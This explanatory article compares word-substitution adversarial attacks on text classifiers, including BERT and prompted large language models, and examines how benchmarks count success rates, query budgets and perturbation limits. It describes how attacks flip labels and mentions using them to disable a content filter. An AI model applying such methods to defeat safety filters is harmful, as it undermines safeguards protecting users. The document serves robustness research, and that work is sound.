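# Comparing text adversarial attacks fairly across sentiment, topic and entailment datasets

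## What is being compared when text attacks are benchmarked?

A text adversarial attack changes a few words in an input that a classifier labels correctly, so that the classifier gives a different label while a human reader would still give the original one. Researchers build these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, see which words its output depends on, and produce extra training examples. They rank the attacks by running them against the same kinds of classifier on public datasets of reviews, questions and sentence pairs.

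BERT, a language model that researchers often train further into a classifier, labels the movie review "Highly watchable stuff" as positive. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, replaced "highly" with "exceedingly". BERT's label changed to negative, though a reader would still see the review as positive.

The victim model is the classifier under attack, which in this example is BERT. Other common victims are WordCNN and WordLSTM, two older kinds of neural network, and DistilBERT and ALBERT, which are smaller variants of BERT. Recent papers also attack large language models prompted to answer with a label.

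Adversarial attacks came to text from image recognition, where noise too faint for a person to see can make a model label a pig as an airliner. Text has no equivalent. As TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out, two texts are indistinguishable only if they are identical, so researchers have had to settle for similarity. Some attacks introduce small typos so that the text looks similar. Others replace whole words with synonyms so that the meaning stays similar, and these make up most of the rankings on datasets such as Yelp and SNLI. Each ranking therefore depends on a rule for how much change is acceptable, and that rule varies between papers.

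### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ first in how much of the victim they can observe. A white-box attack has the victim's parameters and gradients, and can calculate which words push the output towards which label. A soft-label attack has none of that, but it can submit texts and read the victim's confidence in each label. A hard-label attack submits texts too and gets back only the predicted label. (Many papers call the soft-label kind "score-based" and the hard-label kind "decision-based".)

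Without confidence scores, an attacker can learn much less from each query. Suppose a victim model is 97% confident that "Highly watchable stuff" is positive, and 71% confident once the attacker deletes "highly". In a soft-label attack, the attacker sees the drop and learns from this one query that "highly" is a good word to replace. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees "positive" both times and learns almost nothing. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the reason the usual way of ranking words, deleting them one at a time, fails without scores.

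Papers on hard-label attacks argue that their setting is the realistic one, since commercial services often return no scores and limit the number of calls. Soft-label attacks are hard to compare fairly with hard-label ones because they get more information from each call. Zhu and colleagues include several soft-label attacks in their experiments but present them as reference points.

Some attacks also train a substitute model and study that instead of the victim. This reduces calls to the victim but requires training data and computing time, which a query count doesn't include.

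### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a software library that breaks every attack into the same four parts. This breakdown is useful outside the library too, because it separates factors that a single success rate combines.

The *goal function* determines whether the attack has succeeded. For the movie review, the attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than "positive". With more than two labels, an attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one.

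The *transformation* generates candidate edits. It might look up "highly" in a thesaurus, find the words with the nearest word vectors, or use a language model to predict a replacement. Many of the attacks in current rankings use counter-fitted word vectors, which are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms lie apart.

The *constraints* throw out candidates that change the text too much or in the wrong way. A constraint may require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, limit the share of words the attack may change, or set a minimum similarity between the old sentence and the new one.

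The *search method* decides which of the remaining candidates to try on the victim, and in what order.

TextFooler, a soft-label attack that many papers compare against, shows how the parts fit together. Its goal is untargeted misclassification. Its transformation replaces words with their neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors. Its constraints cover word-vector distance, part of speech and whole-sentence similarity. Its search method ranks words by importance and replaces them greedily in that order.

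An attack's transformation and constraints together define its search space, which is the set of edited texts it may consider. Maheshwary and colleagues allow up to 50 synonyms per word, so each position has at most 51 options, including the original word. A three-word review therefore has up to 51³ = 132,651 versions, and an 18-word review has up to around 5 × 10³⁰. Filters for part of speech and common words greatly reduce these numbers, but an attack with a few hundred calls to the model can still try only a tiny fraction of the remaining versions, which is why so much of the research goes into search methods.

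An attack may have the highest success rate because it had more synonyms to choose from or looser constraints, rather than because it has the best search method. For this reason, the documentation of TextAttack, which now covers 24 published attacks, advises against comparing them in their original settings. Morris and colleagues also complained that researchers tested their attacks on different samples and different victim models, and left out small details needed to repeat the work.

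### Two ways to search without scores

Hard-label attacks work around the missing scores in two broad ways. These approaches fail differently, which affects how a benchmark's rules apply to them.

The older approach starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the victim and then repairs it. Papers call this "outside-in", picturing the victim's decision boundary as a line around the original text. The attack of Maheshwary and colleagues is the model for most later ones:

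1. Swap words for random synonyms until the label flips, or until 30% of the words have changed.
2. Put original words back, as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Use a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of candidate texts, to find versions closer in meaning to the original.

The attack flips the victim's prediction early here, often within a modest number of calls, and uses the remaining calls to improve the text. If the calls run out too soon, the resulting text fools the victim but has far too many changes. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random start but replaces the repair stage with a sampling procedure that repeatedly revisits the changed positions. Earlier methods tended to fix one position and move on.

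The other approach, "inside-out", starts from the original text and edits towards the boundary. It must determine which words matter before changing any. LimeAttack does this by masking random words, recording the label each time, and fitting a simple linear model to the labels. The model's weights are then used to rank the words. LimeAttack uses as many masked versions as the text has words, so an 18-word review requires 18 calls before the first substitution.

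Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object in *PivotAttack* that such a ranking scores each word by itself. Their attack searches for a small group of words that keeps the label stable when other words are masked. In the fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great", finds that this word alone does not keep the label stable enough, and adds "character". It chooses which groups to test further with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a standard method for dividing a limited number of trials among competing options. The attack may use up to 80% of its calls on this search, and it then replaces the words in the group it finds.

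When an inside-out attack fails, it has typically changed few words without changing the label. A strict limit on changed words is therefore likely to hurt outside-in attacks more, especially when few model calls are allowed, and a benchmark without such a limit is likely to make them look better than they are.

### Three tasks, nine datasets

The datasets in these comparisons cover three tasks. In *sentiment classification*, the victim model classifies a review as positive or negative. Yelp contains business reviews, Amazon contains product reviews, and MR, SST-2 and IMDB contain movie reviews. MR and SST-2 use single sentences, while IMDB uses whole reviews. For Yelp, Maheshwary and colleagues count one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and leave out three-star reviews.

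In *topic classification* the victim assigns a text to a subject. Each text in the Yahoo dataset combines a question from Yahoo Answers with its top answer, and there are ten subjects, including "health" and "family and relationships". Each text in AG News combines a news article's title with its description, and there are four subjects. As in sentiment classification, changing one word can change the label. Maheshwary and colleagues replaced "computer" with "machinery" in a question about antivirus software, and BERT's label changed from technology to music.

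Unlike sentiment and topic classification, *textual entailment* takes a pair of sentences as input, a premise and a hypothesis. The victim model predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). SNLI and MultiNLI are the standard datasets. MultiNLI covers several genres and has two test sets, a "matched" one from the genres in the training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres.

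Maheshwary and colleagues give an example whose premise places larger ski resorts 90 minutes away. The hypothesis says that a 90-minute journey could take us to larger ski resorts, and BERT correctly labels the pair "entailment". When "skating" replaces "ski" in the hypothesis, BERT predicts "neutral". That is arguably the right label for the new pair, since a ski resort need not offer skating. Replacing one noun can change the correct label of an entailment pair, but it seldom changes the sentiment of a restaurant review.

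The lengths below for the first seven datasets come from Liang and colleagues. Maheshwary and colleagues and Guo and colleagues agree on the lengths for AG News and IMDB, which Liang and colleagues do not use.

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Classes | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Sentiment | Business reviews | 2 | 133 |
| Yahoo | Topic | Questions with answers | 10 | 151 |
| MR | Sentiment | Movie-review sentences | 2 | 18 |
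| Amazon | Sentiment | Product reviews | 2 | 79 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | Movie-review sentences | 2 | 8 |
| SNLI | Entailment | Sentence pairs | 3 | 20 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | Sentence pairs, several genres | 3 | 11 |
| AG News | Topic | News titles and descriptions | 4 | 43 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | Whole movie reviews | 2 | 215 |

The average of 8 for SST-2 covers the whole corpus, but Liang and colleagues attacked only sentences of more than 10 words, because their limit on changes left too little room to alter shorter ones. Their SST-2 results therefore come from longer sentences than the table's average.

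Papers also report different text lengths for the same dataset. The differences hardly matter for Yelp and MR, which Maheshwary and colleagues put at 152 and 20 words, but they do for SNLI, where the same paper gives 8 words against 20 elsewhere. One figure probably covers the hypothesis alone and the other covers the premise and hypothesis together. One changed word is 12.5% of an 8-word text and 5% of a 20-word text, so a 10% limit would forbid the edit in the first case and allow it in the second.

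### What papers measure

Most papers report some selection from the following measures.

- **Success rate:** the share of attacked texts whose label the attack flips within the stated limits.
- **After-attack accuracy:** the share of test texts that the victim still labels correctly when the attack is over.
- **Perturbation rate:** the fraction of a text's words that the attack changed.
- **Semantic similarity:** the closeness of the original and the altered text, usually according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors.
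- **Query count:** the number of calls to the victim.
- **Grammatical errors:** the mistakes that an automatic checker, usually LanguageTool, finds in the altered text, or the increase over the original.
- **Perplexity:** how improbable the altered text is according to a language model such as GPT-2, as a stand-in for clumsiness.
- **Label agreement:** the share of altered texts to which human readers, or a second model, still give the original label.

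The first two measure how often an attack works, and the query count measures how many calls to the victim it needs. The others are all meant to check whether the altered text is still a fair test of the victim. An attack can nearly always score better on one measure by scoring worse on another, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which of the other measures were held fixed.

### Three protocols from 2026

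PivotAttack, LBA and OASIS appeared within about five months of each other. All three concern hard-label attacks and use several of the same datasets and victim models, but they set very different rules.

Liang and colleagues allow 100 calls per text, and their cap on changed words starts at 10% and rises with the number of unused calls. Guo and colleagues don't cap changed words. They give each dataset three call budgets (tiny, tight and moderate), scaled to the average number of calls TextFooler needs on that dataset. They also start every hard-label attack with the same random procedure and count the calls it uses. Because this shared start largely determines which predictions flip, their experiment mainly compares the quality of the altered texts.

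*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three existing attacks in a fixed order on the same original text and stops at the first acceptable flip. The three attacks share a budget of 1,000 calls. Xiao and Liang also worked on PivotAttack, so the tenfold difference in budget is between two papers from the same group.

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the benchmark's rules. Suppose an attack flips a classifier's label for a 20-word movie review after 70 calls by changing three words, or 15% of the text. Guo and colleagues would count this under their tight and moderate budgets but not under their tiny one. Chen and colleagues would reject it because it exceeds their 10% cap. Liang and colleagues might accept it, depending on how far the unused calls had raised their cap.

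Suppose an attack changes one word in a 150-word Yelp review and flips its predicted label after 350 calls, with a similarity score of 0.95. Liang and colleagues would count this as a failure because it exceeds their limit of 100 calls. Chen and colleagues would count it as a success, as would Guo and colleagues under their two larger budgets.

| Rule | PivotAttack | LBA | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
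| Paper | Liang and colleagues, March 2026 | Guo and colleagues, July 2026 | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Query budget per text | 100 | MR: 50, 100, 150; AG News: 100, 200, 300; Yelp: 200, 400, 600; IMDB: 400, 700, 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Texts | 1,000 per dataset | 500 | 1,000 per evaluation |
| Perturbation cap | 10% base, rising with unused queries | None | 10% |
| Similarity floor | None stated | None | 0.9 |
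| Texts that count | Not specified | Attack defined for texts the victim gets right | Only texts the victim first gets right |
| Datasets | Yelp, Yahoo, MR, Amazon, SST-2, SNLI, MultiNLI | MR, AG News, Yelp, IMDB | SST-2, AG News, Yahoo, Yelp; MR for choosing the order of attacks |
| Victims | WordCNN, WordLSTM, BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 | WordCNN, WordLSTM, BERT, LLaMA 2, Vicuna, GPT-4o | WordCNN, WordLSTM, DistilBERT, Qwen2.5 |
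| Runs averaged | 3 | Not specified | 3 |

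## How is the success rate counted?

Suppose a victim model labels 1,000 reviews and gets 800 right. An attack then flips 200 of those 800 to the wrong label. The 200 reviews that the model had already mislabeled stay mislabeled. Papers report this result in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over originally correct texts | 200 ÷ 800 | 25% |
| Success rate over all texts | (200 + 200) ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
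| Accuracy under attack (or after-attack accuracy) | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |

The 40% figure counts the victim's own mistakes as successes for the attack. An attack that changed nothing would score 20% by that count, and 0% over originally correct texts. Texts the victim already gets wrong have to be left out because there is no correct prediction for the attack to change. Including them can also make the attack's other averages look better than they should, since these texts may need no changed words and very few calls to the victim.

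The two success rates differ by a predictable amount:

*inflation = clean error × (1 − success rate over originally correct texts)*

In the example, the inflation is 20% × 75%, or 15 percentage points. It is largest when the victim model makes many mistakes and the attack usually fails, and it almost disappears when the attack nearly always works. Benchmarks with small query budgets produce low success rates, so the choice of denominator matters most there.

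TextAttack's documentation has an example of the stricter count. The victim model misclassified 43 of 200 movie reviews before any attack, so TextAttack skipped those. It attacked the other 157 and flipped the model's prediction on 128. That is a success rate of 81.5% (128 of 157) and an accuracy under attack of 14.5% (29 of 200). Counting the 43 earlier mistakes as successes would have given a success rate of 85.5% (171 of 200).

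### Accuracy under attack answers a different question

Accuracy under attack tells an operator how often a classifier would be right if someone attacked every input. It mixes the quality of the classifier with its resistance to attack:

*accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate over originally correct texts)*

A classifier can therefore improve on this measure while becoming easier to attack. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, and their results include an example. They trained GPT-2-medium to detect gender bias in text, with and without earlier training on related kinds of bias. The earlier training raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6%. It also raised the attacks' success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%, yet accuracy under attack rose slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%.

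The simplest remedy is to report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate together. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) does this in its comparison of defences. Its undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and an accuracy under attack of 19.1% against TextFooler. These figures give a success rate of 79.8% over originally correct texts, close to the reported 79.6%. The looser count would have given 80.9%, so a reader can tell that the paper counted only originally correct texts.

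### What the attack papers write down

Chen and colleagues state explicitly that they first query the victim model with the original text. If the model misclassifies it, they skip the text and leave it out of the success rate.

Maheshwary and colleagues mostly report accuracy under attack, but they give success rates in a table comparing their attack with earlier ones. In six of the seven rows for their attack, the success rate is exactly 100% minus the accuracy under attack, which suggests that they counted texts the model had misclassified before the attack as successes. This makes little difference in their case, since they report 97.6% for WordCNN on Yahoo and leaving those texts out gives 96.6%.

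Whether to count texts the model already misclassified matters a good deal for Zhu and colleagues, who allow only 100 queries. Their formula divides the number of texts whose final label differs from the true one by the total number of texts. They cite the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) for this definition, but the formula there has a term in the denominator that equals 1 if the model first labelled the text correctly and 0 if it did not. Taken literally, that formula divides by zero for every text the model first got wrong, so the intention was presumably to leave those texts out. LimeAttack's published procedure also stops as soon as the label differs from the true one, which is already the case at the start for a misclassified text.

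If the experiments followed the written formula, the stricter rate is easy to recover:

*corrected rate = (published rate − clean error) ÷ clean accuracy*

This correction lowers LimeAttack's success rate against BERT from 37.4% to 20.9% on Yahoo and from 27.8% to 21.9% on SST-2. The published figures make Yahoo look much easier to attack than SST-2, but the corrected rates are almost equal.

The formula also affects a claim about large language models. Zhu and colleagues attacked five of them on 100 movie-review texts each and concluded that models with higher clean accuracy resist attacks better. The formula itself creates part of that relationship, because every mistake on the clean texts adds to the "success rate". The conclusion mostly holds after correction. The published rates range from 25% for ChatGPT to 61% for GPT-3, the corrected rates range from about 18% to 52%, and the five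 models stay in the same order.

### Do PivotAttack's rates include earlier mistakes?

Liang and colleagues define the success rate as "the proportion of successfully misclassified examples" and say that they follow earlier work such as LimeAttack. This definition is compatible with either count, and so is their formal statement of the attack's goal. The goal requires only that the victim's label differ from the one it first predicted, so on a text that the victim originally got wrong, the attack could "succeed" by correcting the mistake.

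Judging from its published numbers, the paper appears to use the looser count, which treats the victim's earlier mistakes as successes. Its main results cover eight victims on five datasets, or 40 pairs, with eight attacks on each. All 320 success rates are higher than the victim's clean error, as are all 24 rates for the entailment datasets. The looser count guarantees this pattern, but it could also occur if every attack were strong enough.

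The victim models with very high clean error provide stronger evidence. Gemma 3, used zero-shot (with a prompt but no training on the task), mislabels 80.4% of the Yahoo texts before any attack, and the eight attacks on it score between 82.8% and 88.7%. On Yelp, where the same model's clean error is 18.3%, they score between 23.3% and 39.8%.

A comparison with Chen and colleagues, who do leave out mistakes the victim made before the attack, gives some further support. The two papers share five attacks and four victims on Yahoo, not counting zero-shot models, which gives 20 results to compare. An attack with 100 queries should usually do worse than the same attack with 1,000, but in 10 of the 20 cases the published rate at 100 queries is higher. After the correction, all 20 rates at 100 queries are lower.

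Other evidence fits this explanation less well. On SST-2, the hard-label attack TextHacker flips 27.1% of DistilBERT's labels with 100 queries in one paper and 15.1% with 1,000 in the other. DistilBERT's clean error there is only 1.4%, so the correction barely helps, and something else must explain the difference. The perturbation rates are also mixed. If most "successes" on Yahoo needed no edits, the average share of changed words should be very low for zero-shot victims. LimeAttack does change only 0.8% of words with Gemma 3, against 3.0% with BERT, but TextHacker changes 4.0% with zero-shot Qwen2.5, about the same as with BERT. TextHacker starts by substituting words at random, so it may have edited texts that the model already misclassified, but the paper doesn't include the data needed to check this.

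### What the correction changes

The table below shows PivotAttack's own published rates from Liang and colleagues, followed by the corrected rates. All figures are percentages.

| Victim | Yelp | Yahoo | MR | Amazon | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7 → 6.4 | 39.7 → 23.8 | 47.5 → 38.2 | 15.5 → 10.3 | 30.6 → 29.6 |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8 → 26.3 | 88.7 → 42.3 | 62.2 → 47.1 | 34.9 → 18.3 | 54.6 → 25.6 |
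| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1 → 5.7 | 93.5 → 72.6 | 44.1 → 29.9 | 21.8 → 11.6 | 52.6 → 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9 → 2.2 | 46.2 → 15.9 | 32.1 → 30.0 | 6.5 → 3.7 | 29.6 → 26.5 |

For zero-shot Gemma 3, the published success rates make Yahoo look far easier to attack than MR (88.7% against 62.2%). After the correction, MR is slightly easier (47% against 42%). The correction also reverses the order of Yahoo and SST-2 for BERT, a stronger victim that classifies 79.1% of the Yahoo texts correctly.

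Correcting the success rate can also change comparisons between victim models. On MR, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 (training it further on the task) lowers the attack's uncorrected success rate from 44.1% to 32.1%, but the corrected rate barely changes, from 29.9% to 30.0%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more accurate on this dataset without making its correct answers harder to flip. On the other four datasets, fine-tuning does lower the corrected rate.

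For attacks on the same victim and dataset, the correction subtracts the same number from each success rate and divides by the same number, so it changes the gaps between attacks but not their order. On Yahoo with zero-shot Gemma 3, the hard-label attacks PivotAttack and TextHoaxer look close at 88.7% and 82.8%, because both rates include the same mistakes by the victim. Their corrected rates are 42% and 12%.

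These corrected figures are estimates. They assume that the published clean accuracy describes the same texts that the attacks received, and that every text the model misclassified before the attack counted as a success. If an attack changed more words than the limit allowed in some of those misclassified texts, they would not have counted, and the correction would subtract too much. The correction also relies on the clean accuracies being right, and a few look implausibly high.

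### From 93% to 14%

The two papers differ most on TextHacker's success rate on Yahoo against zero-shot Qwen2.5. Liang and colleagues report 93.1% with 100 queries per text, while Chen and colleagues report 14.2% with 1,000.

The denominator explains part of the difference. Liang and colleagues' Qwen2.5 labels only 23.7% of the Yahoo texts correctly, so 76.3 of the 93.1 points could be mistakes it made before the attack. Subtracting those leaves 16.8 points, and dividing by 23.7 gives a corrected rate of about 71%, still five times the other paper's figure. If the model labeled 237 of 1,000 texts correctly before the attack, TextHacker would flip about 168 of them at the corrected rate and 34 at the other paper's rate.

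Lower victim accuracy in the second experiment is an unlikely explanation. Clean accuracy would have to be about 8% for a strict success rate of 14.2% to become a loose one of 93.1%, and random guessing among ten topics gets about 10%.

TextHacker also ranks second of eight attacks by success rate on this victim and dataset in one paper, but last of ten in the other. Changing the denominator can't cause that difference in rank. Fine-tuning even has opposite effects in the two papers. TextHacker's corrected rate on Yahoo falls from 71% to 15% when Liang and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2.5, but rises from 14.2% to 23.3% in Chen and colleagues' results.

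Several other things differ between the two experiments:

- **Limits on edits:** the fixed cap and similarity floor of Chen and colleagues are stricter than Liang and colleagues' rising cap.
- **Queries:** the paper with the far lower success rate allows ten times as many, so this difference makes the gap harder to explain.
- **Victim and prompt:** Liang and colleagues use the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and print their prompt for the ten topics. Chen and colleagues' main text gives neither a model size nor a prompt.
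- **Texts:** each paper uses 1,000, but not necessarily the same 1,000.
- **Refusals:** only Liang and colleagues state a rule for texts that the model refuses to label.

The stricter limits on edits probably explain much of the difference, since an attack that flips the victim model's prediction can still count as a failure if it exceeds them. The published results don't show how much they explain. To find out, someone would have to rerun TextHacker on the same victim model and texts, changing one rule at a time.

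### When the model refuses to answer

Unlike an ordinary classifier, which always returns a label, a large language model may refuse to answer. Liang and colleagues exclude texts that trigger a refusal, but they don't report how many texts this removed or whether the rule covers refusals that began only after the attack had edited the text.

Dropping a text that the model refuses to classify even before the attack is reasonable, because there is no correct label to flip. Refusals during the attack are harder to handle. If the model classifies 700 texts correctly, and an attack flips 175 of them and causes a refusal on another 50, dropping the refusals gives a success rate of 175 ÷ 650, or 26.9%. Counting them as failed attacks gives 25%, and counting them as successes gives 32.1%.

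How to count a refusal depends on the purpose of the attack. If the aim is to make a content filter stop working, a refusal may be as useful to the attacker as a wrong label, but it isn't a wrong judgement if the aim is to test whether synonyms change the model's judgement. Dropping refused texts also makes attacks harder to rank, because two attacks may provoke refusals on different texts, and their success rates would then come from different sets. Reporting refusals as a separate number avoids this. The same goes for replies that don't fit the requested format, such as a sentence where the prompt asked for a single digit.

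### Any wrong label or a particular one

All the attack papers discussed in this section count untargeted attacks. On a sentiment dataset with two labels, untargeted and targeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong label. On Yahoo, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any of the nine wrong topics, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "health". The targeted success rate on Yahoo therefore cannot exceed the untargeted rate for the same edited texts, and it is likely to be much lower.

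Targeted attacks also need a version of the rule about earlier mistakes. If the victim already labels a question about football as "health", that question should not count as a success for an attack whose target label is "health".

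## How is the amount of change to a text limited and scored?

If an attack could replace every word of a positive review, it could make the review negative, and the victim model would be right to change its label. A label flip therefore reveals a weakness only if the text stays close to the original. Papers measure this closeness in four main ways. Some papers reject a flip if the text changed too much, while others count every flip and report how large the changes were.

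### Four measures of change

The simplest measure is the perturbation rate. Most of the attacks compared here swap words one for one, so the original and altered texts have the same number of words, *L*, and can be compared position by position:

*perturbation rate = number of positions where the words differ ÷ L*

The perturbation rate, the percentage of words changed, counts all swaps equally. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, while changing "compare" to "compares" only makes the line ungrammatical. Both edits change one word in eight, so both have a perturbation rate of 12.5%.

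Semantic similarity is meant to catch the first kind of damage. The score is the cosine of the angle between the sentence encoder's vectors for the two texts, *u* and *v*:

*similarity = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)*

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs, so they are an imprecise measure of similarity in meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that requiring a minimum similarity does not reliably remove substitutions that change the meaning.

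The score also depends on how much text the encoder receives. TextFooler encodes only the replaced word and seven words on either side, while some other attacks encode the whole text. One badly chosen word will usually lower the score of a 15-word window more than the score of a 150-word review, so the same minimum similarity is stricter for the window. Scores can also differ within a paper. For SST-2 and BERT, Zhu and colleagues give LimeAttack a similarity of 96.4% in one table and 94.6% in another. The other attacks' scores differ between the tables by a similar amount, and the paper doesn't explain why.

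Perplexity, the stand-in for fluency, combines the probabilities that a language model gives to each of the *n* words, given the words before it:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of the log probabilities)*

Unusual wording gives a text a high perplexity. Some original texts are already unusual, so the change from the original is more informative than the final value. On Yelp, Guo and colleagues report a perplexity of 105 for LBA's texts and 199 for TextHoaxer's, but not the perplexity of the originals. Readers can therefore rank the two attacks but can't tell how much either one raised the perplexity.

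Perplexity doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed, and it can be a poor measure of fluency too. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) altered texts with misspellings, stray characters and irrelevant phrases. The results scored as more fluent under their language model than the output of the other attacks. They suspect this is because the model's training data contained a lot of informal writing from places like Twitter.

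Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool and found that half of TextFooler's altered texts had more grammatical errors than the originals. Across 3,115 texts from TextFooler and another attack, the number of phrases like "a grates", with "a" before a plural, rose from 20 to 294. But an error count of zero doesn't guarantee good grammar because, according to Chiang and Lee, LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. It also works poorly on MR, whose texts are all in lower case.

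### A limit, a score or a target

Perturbation rate and similarity can each be used as a limit that determines whether a flip counts as a success, or reported afterwards as a score. Zhu and colleagues cap the perturbation rate at 10% and report similarity as a score. Chen and colleagues use both measures as limits in OASIS. Guo and colleagues count every flip as a success and report all four measures as scores.

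OASIS gives an example of a limit on the perturbation rate. HQAAttack, the first of the three attacks in OASIS, flipped DistilBERT's label for a movie review by changing two words, one of them from "territory" to "realm". The review is 18 words long as printed, so the perturbation rate was 11.1%, and OASIS rejected the flip. VIWHard, the next attack, flipped the label by changing only the other word. Its perturbation rate was 5.6%, and OASIS accepted the result.

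Small differences between limits can change which texts pass. Zhu and colleagues require a perturbation rate below 10%, while OASIS also accepts exactly 10%, so a 20-word text with two changed words passes only in OASIS. The timing of the check can also affect the result. TextFooler checks its constraints at every step and can try another word when a constraint isn't met. OASIS checks the text that each attack returns, so an attack may pass over an acceptable text and return an unacceptable one.

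An attack can also use these measures to guide its search. LBA chooses edits partly by a weighted sum of perturbation rate (50%), similarity (25%), grammar (15%) and perplexity (10%). Guo and colleagues then use the same four measures to compare LBA with other attacks, most of which optimize for fewer of them. Good scores are weaker evidence of quality when an attack has optimized for them, although aiming for fluent text is reasonable. Their separate tests with GPT-4o and human readers are therefore more informative.

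Morris and colleagues show how much limits on edits can affect an attack's success rate. They kept TextFooler's search method but raised the minimum similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They also raised the minimum similarity between the original and edited sentences to 0.98 and rejected any edit that added an error LanguageTool could detect. They chose both similarity thresholds by asking people whether the edits preserved the meaning. The table gives the success rates against BERT, in percent, including those with each new limit removed in turn.

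| Limits | Yelp | IMDB | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 93.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| All three stricter limits | 5.3 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the word-similarity limit | 74.6 | 87.1 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Without the sentence-similarity floor | 22.9 | 45.0 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the grammar check | 5.8 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

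The limit on word similarity affects the success rate most. Removing the grammar check hardly changes it, although 61% of TextFooler's original successful attacks on Yelp introduced grammatical errors. The similarity limits probably already exclude most ungrammatical replacements.

### Why TextHoaxer scores 5.8% and 97%

TextHoaxer is an outside-in hard-label attack. On Yelp reviews with BERT as the victim model, Liang and colleagues report a 5.8% success rate for it, while Guo and colleagues report 97.13%.

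Guo and colleagues do not cap how much of a text an attack may change. With 200 queries per text, TextHoaxer changed an average of 17.22% of the words in the reviews whose predicted label it flipped, or about 26 words in a review of average length. In Liang and colleagues' PivotAttack experiments, TextHoaxer changed an average of only 3.4% of the words in the texts it flipped, or four to five words.

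Every other hard-label attack in that part of Guo and colleagues' experiment also has a success rate of 97.13%. All five attacks use the same random starting procedure and keep the label wrong while they improve the text afterwards, so they all succeed on exactly the reviews whose label this procedure flips before it runs out of queries. The attacks differ in how many words they change, as the table shows for BERT on Yelp.

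| | 200 queries | 400 queries | 600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of all five attacks | 97.13% | 99.38% | 99.59% |
| Words changed by HLA | 34.22% | 25.34% | 20.16% |
| Words changed by HQA-Attack | 23.68% | 16.66% | 12.93% |
| Words changed by LeapAttack | 23.03% | 17.03% | 12.55% |
| Words changed by TextHoaxer | 17.22% | 13.68% | 11.33% |
| Words changed by LBA | 8.15% | 7.26% | 6.59% |

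HLA is the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, which other papers call HLBB. With a 10% cap on the amount of change, the five attacks would probably no longer tie, because only LBA's average change is below 10%. Differences in text quality would then appear as differences in success rate.

The missing cap is only one reason for the gap between 5.8% and 97%. Liang and colleagues allow 100 queries, half of Guo and colleagues' smallest Yelp budget. Their 5.8% also seems to include reviews that BERT had already misclassified, and leaving those out would lower it to about 2.4%. The two papers may also have used different BERT classifiers and different reviews.

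The number of queries can greatly affect the success rate even with a cap in place. Against DistilBERT on Yelp, Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 7.0% for TextHoaxer with 100 queries. Chen and colleagues report 63.8% with 1,000 queries, despite a fixed cap of 10% and a similarity floor of 0.9. The cap alone therefore probably does not explain the whole gap between 5.8% and 97%.

To separate the two effects, a reader would need to know how many of TextHoaxer's flips in the uncapped experiment were within 10%:

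*success rate with a cap = success rate without a cap × share of flips within the cap*

For example, if one flip in five were within the 10% cap, the 97.13% rate would fall to 19.4%. Guo and colleagues plot these shares for their smallest budgets in an appendix. A rate calculated this way could be too low, because an attack designed for the cap might return a different text that stays within it.

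### Why a weak attack can seem gentle

Papers usually average the perturbation rate over only the texts where the attack succeeded. If failures were included, an attack that returned every text unchanged would score a perfect 0%. But averaging over successes favors attacks that succeed only on easy texts.

Suppose two attacks each try to flip a model's labels for ten reviews of 100 words. Attack A flips four easy reviews by changing two words in each. Attack B flips the same four by changing one word in each, and also flips four harder reviews by changing eight words in each.

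| | Reviews flipped | Average perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 of 10 | 2% |
| Attack B | 8 of 10 | (4 × 1% + 4 × 8%) ÷ 8 = 4.5% |

Attack B makes fewer changes to every review that both attacks flip, yet its average is more than twice as high.

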